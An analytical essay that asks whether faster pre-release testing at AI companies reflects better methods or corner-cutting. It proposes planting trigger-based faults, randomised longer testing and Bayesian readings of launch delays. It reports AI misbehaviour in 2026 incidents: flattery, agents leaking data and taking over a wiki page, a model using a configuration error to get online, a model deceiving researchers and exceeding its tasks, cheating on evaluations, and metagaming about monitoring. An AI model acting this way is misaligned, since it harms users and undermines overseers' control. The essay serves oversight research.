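Suppose a fault does 100 units of harm a day. A slow company has one fault and takes ten days to repair it, while a fast company has two faults but repairs each in a day.

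| Lasting harm per fault | Slow company | Fast company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 |
| 5,000 units | 6,000 | 10,200 |

The fast company does much better when repairs undo the fault completely, and much worse when most of the harm is permanent.

Even with ordinary software, fast repairs may not make up for more failures. DORA tested whether AI could make instability less harmful, for example by helping teams fix bugs sooner. It found no evidence of this, and teams with unstable software still had worse products and more burnout.

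A company can fix some faults in an AI model after release, but it can't always reverse the harm they cause. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but it couldn't undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice. When OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, shutting them down couldn't keep the data from anyone who had already seen it. A company also can't take back instructions for a biological weapon once a model has given them to someone.

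A company can't repair a fault until it notices it, and while a crashed website is obvious within minutes, other problems take much longer to appear. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on early evidence of benefit. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, typically by adding warnings, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that early approval caused the problems. But if some faults in AI models take even a fraction of that time to appear, a company could release several successors to a model before discovering its faults.

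A company that can quickly detect and undo changes in a model's tone has a reasonable case for testing tone less before launch, but the same ability does little to justify a shorter test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

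## What evidence would favour one explanation over the other

Comparisons with medicine and ordinary software can't show whether a particular AI company is cutting corners, but evidence about the company itself could, if corner-cutting and better methods would lead to different results. For example, a company that has become faster at testing can still act on a bad finding, while one that drops tests to meet a launch date is less likely to delay the launch because of one.

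A company can cut corners and improve its testing methods at the same time, so the useful question is which accounts for most of the time saved.

### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | If methods have improved | If companies are cutting corners | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total testing effort as days fall | Test runs and computing power hold steady or rise, even if staff hours fall | All three fall | Stronger models need more testing, so effort can rise and still fall short |
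| Use of the time saved | Staff run harder tests | The company launches earlier | Staff may add harder tests only because models have outgrown the old ones |
| Effect of findings on launch dates | Serious findings often cause delays | Launch dates rarely move | Companies may announce delays but keep quiet about findings they overrode |
| Testing time after a rival's launch | About the same as usual | Shorter than usual | Rivals may finish similar models at about the same time |
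| Longer follow-up | Rarely overturns the launch verdict | Overturns it more often | Later testers may have better tools |
| Serious problems found after release | No more common for the same amount of use | More common | More users, stronger models, better detection and fuller disclosure can all raise the count |

The number of problems found after release is especially easy to misread. Suppose a company finds 10 serious problems in its released models one year and 30 the next. If people used the models four times as much in the second year, the number of problems found per use fell by a quarter. If the company also went from finding a quarter of the problems to finding half, the true totals were 40 and 60, and the true number per use fell by more than 60%.

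A rising rate wouldn't prove that testing had got worse either, because a stronger model can cause more serious problems even if the company tests it just as well.

Outsiders can roughly adjust for the number of users, but not for incidents they never hear about. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that evidence had emerged of a group of OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki page, and that the company had not disclosed it.

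### How far one delay should change someone's mind

Suppose a serious finding delays a launch with probability 0.6 at a company that has improved its methods, and with probability 0.2 at one that is cutting corners. Someone who thinks the two explanations are equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. After one such delay, the odds in favour of better methods are

1 × 0.6/0.2 = 3,

or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

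A launch that goes ahead on schedule despite a serious finding favours corner-cutting. Its probability is 0.4 under better methods and 0.8 under corner-cutting, so it halves the odds of better methods. One delay and one launch on schedule would leave the odds at 1.5 to 1 in favour of better methods.

A delay is weaker evidence for better testing methods when a model has done something too alarming to ignore, because even a developer that cuts corners would probably delay. If the probability of a delay is 0.95 under better testing and 0.8 under corner-cutting, a delay moves even odds only to about 1.2 to 1. In less alarming cases, two delays would raise the odds to 9 to 1 if they were independent, but the second adds little if both come from the same weakness.

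The biggest problem is selective disclosure. Suppose a company has ten serious findings, and outsiders learn only that at least one of them caused a delay. The probability of this is

1 − 0.4^10 ≈ 0.9999

under better methods and

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

under corner-cutting, so the odds hardly move, at 1.1 to 1. If the company published all ten findings and only one had caused a delay, the odds would be about 170 to 1 in favour of corner-cutting. An announced delay therefore means little unless outsiders also know how many serious findings the company had.

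### Planting known faults

Nobody knows how many faults a new model has, so it is hard to say what share of them a company's tests catch. A separate team could address this by training one fault into each of several copies of a model. The faults would be harmless stand-ins for dangerous behaviour, such as revealing a made-up password whenever a user mentions a certain city. Testers would receive these copies mixed with unaltered ones and run their usual checks in the usual time.

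Other testers would put the same copies through the company's older, longer process. Suppose they catch 34 of 40 planted faults. If testers using the short process catch 33, the company has lost almost nothing by speeding up. If they catch only 20, the company has probably dropped work that mattered. The unaltered copies measure false alarms, since testers could otherwise get a perfect score by flagging everything.

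The results also give a rough estimate of how many real faults the model has:

total real faults ≈ real faults found / share of planted faults caught.

If testers catch 30 of 40 planted faults and find 12 real ones, the model has about 12/0.75 = 16 real faults, so about four remain undetected. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but they may well be harder, as researchers who trained models to hide their abilities have cautioned.

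METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended red-teaming several of Anthropic's review processes, including the monitoring of its coding agent, its scans of training environments and its reviews of code changes. One way to do this would be to plant faults and check whether these processes catch them.

### Testing a random half of releases for longer

Companies are likely to spend extra testing time on the models that worry them most, so the results don't show what extra testing would find in a typical release. Companies could learn that by giving extra testing time to models chosen at random.

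After a company had decided to launch a model and recorded its verdict, an outsider would draw lots to decide whether the same testers would spend four more weeks on it. Half of the releases would get this extra testing, and all the launches would go ahead as planned. Because the draw would come after the decision, staff couldn't take extra care with the chosen models beforehand.

From the other half, which would get no extra testing, the company would learn how many problems ordinary use reveals in four weeks anyway. If the verdict failed for six of 20 models with extra testing and one of 20 without it, the company's short tests would be missing a lot that its own staff could find. The company would have to define a failed verdict in advance, for example as a model crossing a capability threshold that the company thought it was below.

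A reassuring result would need data from many releases. If extra testing overturned no verdicts for ten models, the true rate of overturned verdicts could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to below 10% would take 29 models with extra testing and no overturned verdicts, or 58 releases in total if half of them got extra testing. Companies would probably have to pool their results, and closely related models should count for less than separate ones.

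This design can't measure harm that a longer test would have prevented by delaying the launch. A company could measure that harm by postponing some launches at random, but persuading one to do so would be much harder.

### Comparing launches that follow a rival's

The drug studies used deadlines to pick out decisions that regulators may have rushed. A rival's launch could serve the same purpose for AI companies. Researchers would compare launches that came within two weeks of a rival's with all other launches, looking at how long testing lasted, which planned tests the company dropped, and how many serious problems people found later.

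If launches that followed a rival's had less testing and more problems than other launches, that would favour the corner-cutting explanation. If the shorter testing didn't come with more problems, competition may have removed only wasted time.

Frequent launches make this comparison difficult. Suppose a company has two rivals, each of which launches a model every six weeks on its own timetable. The chance that neither has launched in the past two weeks is

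(2/3)² ≈ 44%,

so 56% of the company's launches would count as following a rival's purely by chance. Researchers could get a clearer result by using only surprise launches of much stronger models. They would also need the launch date that the company had planned beforehand, to see whether it moved.

A company under pressure might also launch early only the models it considers easy to test, which would make hurried launches look safer than they are.

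### The public record so far

Nobody has published results from any of these designs for the leading AI companies, so the available evidence consists of announcements, system cards, outside reviews and leaks.

| Company | What happened | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Better methods |
| OpenAI | Slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to test it further (August 2026) | Better methods, weakly |
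| OpenAI | Paused training after the Hugging Face incident (summer 2026) | Neither |
| OpenAI | Paused training again after its monitors caught a model going online (September 2026) | Better methods, weakly |
| OpenAI | Added checks that models must pass before wider internal use (2026) | Better methods, weakly |
| OpenAI | Launched GPT-5.5 before UK AISI could verify its repaired safeguards (April 2026) | Corner-cutting |
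| OpenAI | Corrected the GPT-6 Astra system card after launch (September 2026) | Neither |
| Anthropic | Restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Better methods, weakly |
| Anthropic | Launched Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo (February 2026) | Corner-cutting, weakly |
| Anthropic | Had its verdict on Opus 4.6 reviewed by METR after launch (March 2026) | Both |
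| OpenAI and Anthropic | Faced doubts from employees about unreleased models (November 2026) | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Set intervals for testing (2024) and let METR review its internal models (2026) | Neither |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of test results stopping a launch. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) said the launch had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

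OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of something its own tests had found, as the better-methods explanation predicts. However, even a company cutting corners might have hesitated to launch a model like this so soon after the Hugging Face incident, so the evidence is probably weaker than the 3 to 1 in the invented example. The delay may also have been short, since OpenAI was publishing risk ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

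Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would expand its safety tests of GPT-6 Astra and slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI launched the model 27 days later. Outsiders don't know the original launch date, so they can't tell whether the findings about its cyber capabilities delayed the launch by four weeks or by a day.

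OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, which is some reason to think the findings mattered. It was also following a framework it had written earlier, which leaves less room for a launch date to influence the decision.

### OpenAI's training pauses and blocking checks

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

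The pause was expensive, but it didn't result from a planned safety test. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the incident had caught OpenAI officials unawares. A company might well pause after such an incident whether it had good testing methods or had been cutting corners.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that in September, OpenAI's own monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

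This is better evidence for improved methods, because OpenAI caught the problem and stopped work to its own disadvantage. But the company had already tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident, and a model still got online. Another problem with counting the days between the start of testing and launch is that the count could include days when nobody was testing, such as the 11 days when OpenAI stopped evaluating its most capable models.

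The new checks before internal use may matter more in the long run. According to OpenAI, Astra models must now pass "blocking" alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before staff can use them widely as coding agents. By November, OpenAI required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

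These checks move some testing earlier and can stop a model automatically based on the results, so nobody has to argue for a delay. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in September, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

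If every model passes a company's internal checks, the results can't show whether the company is careful or careless. The evidence for better methods would be much stronger if OpenAI published how many models had failed its internal checks and what it did with those models.

### Corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and had corrected it twice by 22 September. Six days after launch, it clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how one of them related to the Hugging Face incident. It also rewrote a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, to emphasise that OpenAI was measuring only the metagaming that models put into words. It also removed a chart comparing models, to reduce confusion.

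The summary in OpenAI's launch-day version listed good results as evidence that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The corrected summary added a sentence directing readers to the limitations of those results, including the model's awareness of being tested.

On 22 September, OpenAI corrected a misconfigured health test. A more careful check before launch might have caught the error, which slightly favours the corner-cutting explanation. But none of OpenAI's corrections changed its decision to release Astra or Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Most of them changed how readers should interpret a result, and OpenAI could have written those explanations before launch without running more tests.

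The direction of corrections is more informative than their number, which is a poor measure of haste because a company that rechecks its work and publishes a log of changes will seem to make more mistakes than one that does neither. If the mistakes were random, corrections would make a model look worse about half the time, and the chance that five independent corrections would all do so would be 1/2^5, or about 3%. A long run of unfavourable corrections across many system cards would suggest that companies were launching models on overly optimistic results.

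### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 resembles the extra four weeks in the random-half design, except that nobody chose the model at random. METR began six days after launch, asked more than two dozen questions, and submitted its updated review for Anthropic's approval on 4 March, 27 days after launch. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's own misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

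The launch verdict therefore held up, but the evidence for it had gaps. METR listed low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. While measuring the models' time horizons, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it hadn't checked the two models in exactly the same way. METR also wrote that its confidence rested partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic didn't have when it decided to launch.

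The extra time also improved Anthropic's argument. The company revised its report in response to METR's comments, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. Some of this work could have happened before launch if METR had received the draft earlier.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview fits the better-methods explanation if the company gave up sales because of what its tests had shown. But a company might instead limit access because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone. A restricted release also doesn't show how thorough the tests were, and it doesn't stop staff from using the model.

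The launches of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest corner-cutting, because both went ahead while outside evaluators still had open questions. The GPT-5.5 case is stronger evidence because UK AISI had already broken the safeguards once, so another check could easily have changed the result. With Opus 4.6, Apollo hadn't reported a serious finding that Anthropic then ignored.

Google DeepMind's record provides little evidence for either explanation. In its 2024 framework, the company aimed to test models at regular intervals of training progress, and METR examined its most capable internal models in early 2026. Neither fact shows how long its pre-release tests take or how often a finding delays a launch. The lack of known delays could mean that the tests found nothing serious, that the company fixed problems in time, or that it launched despite them.

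### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. More than two dozen sources described these debates to Axios.

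The report partly supports both explanations. The companies were still holding these models back while they struggled to make them safe enough, so doubts about safety were affecting releases. But employees who understood the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Those fears fit the corner-cutting explanation, although they are predictions about future decisions and don't show that anyone had dropped a test.

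The people who spoke to Axios may also have been more worried than their colleagues. A confidential survey of everyone who works on testing would be better evidence, especially if it asked them to name any tests they had wanted to run but couldn't.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow more work on security. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes delay its work for safety, but the delay came before there was a finished model to test, so it favours neither explanation of shorter testing.

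If the employees are right that nobody knows how to control the strongest models, better testing methods won't be enough to make those models safe to release, because a quick, accurate test could still show that a company doesn't know how to control its model.

### The missing data

The public record has the most to offer on whether findings delay launches, and even there it leaves out most of the findings. To judge the other predictions, outsiders would need several kinds of data that companies could publish without revealing how to attack a model:

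- **Effort.** The staff hours, test runs and computing power that went into testing each model, counted the same way for several generations.
- **Launch dates.** The date the company first planned, every later change and the reason for it.
- **Serious findings.** Every finding that reached the people who decide on a launch, including those that didn't delay it.
- **Dropped tests.** The tests that staff had planned but did not finish, and who decided to go ahead without them.
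- **Failed checks.** The number of models that failed a blocking check, and whether the company repaired them, abandoned them or made an exception.
- **Later problems.** Serious problems found after release, with their severity, the amount of use, and how and when someone noticed them.

The available figures on effort are hard to compare. OpenAI's count of outside red-teamers for GPT-4o doesn't show how many hours they worked. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, so it could probably calculate a similar figure for safety testing.

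Planned launch dates would be among the easiest data to collect. When a company first sets a date, it could give that date and a list of the tests it intends to finish to an outside body in confidence. The outside body could publish both after launch, when competitors would gain little from knowing them.
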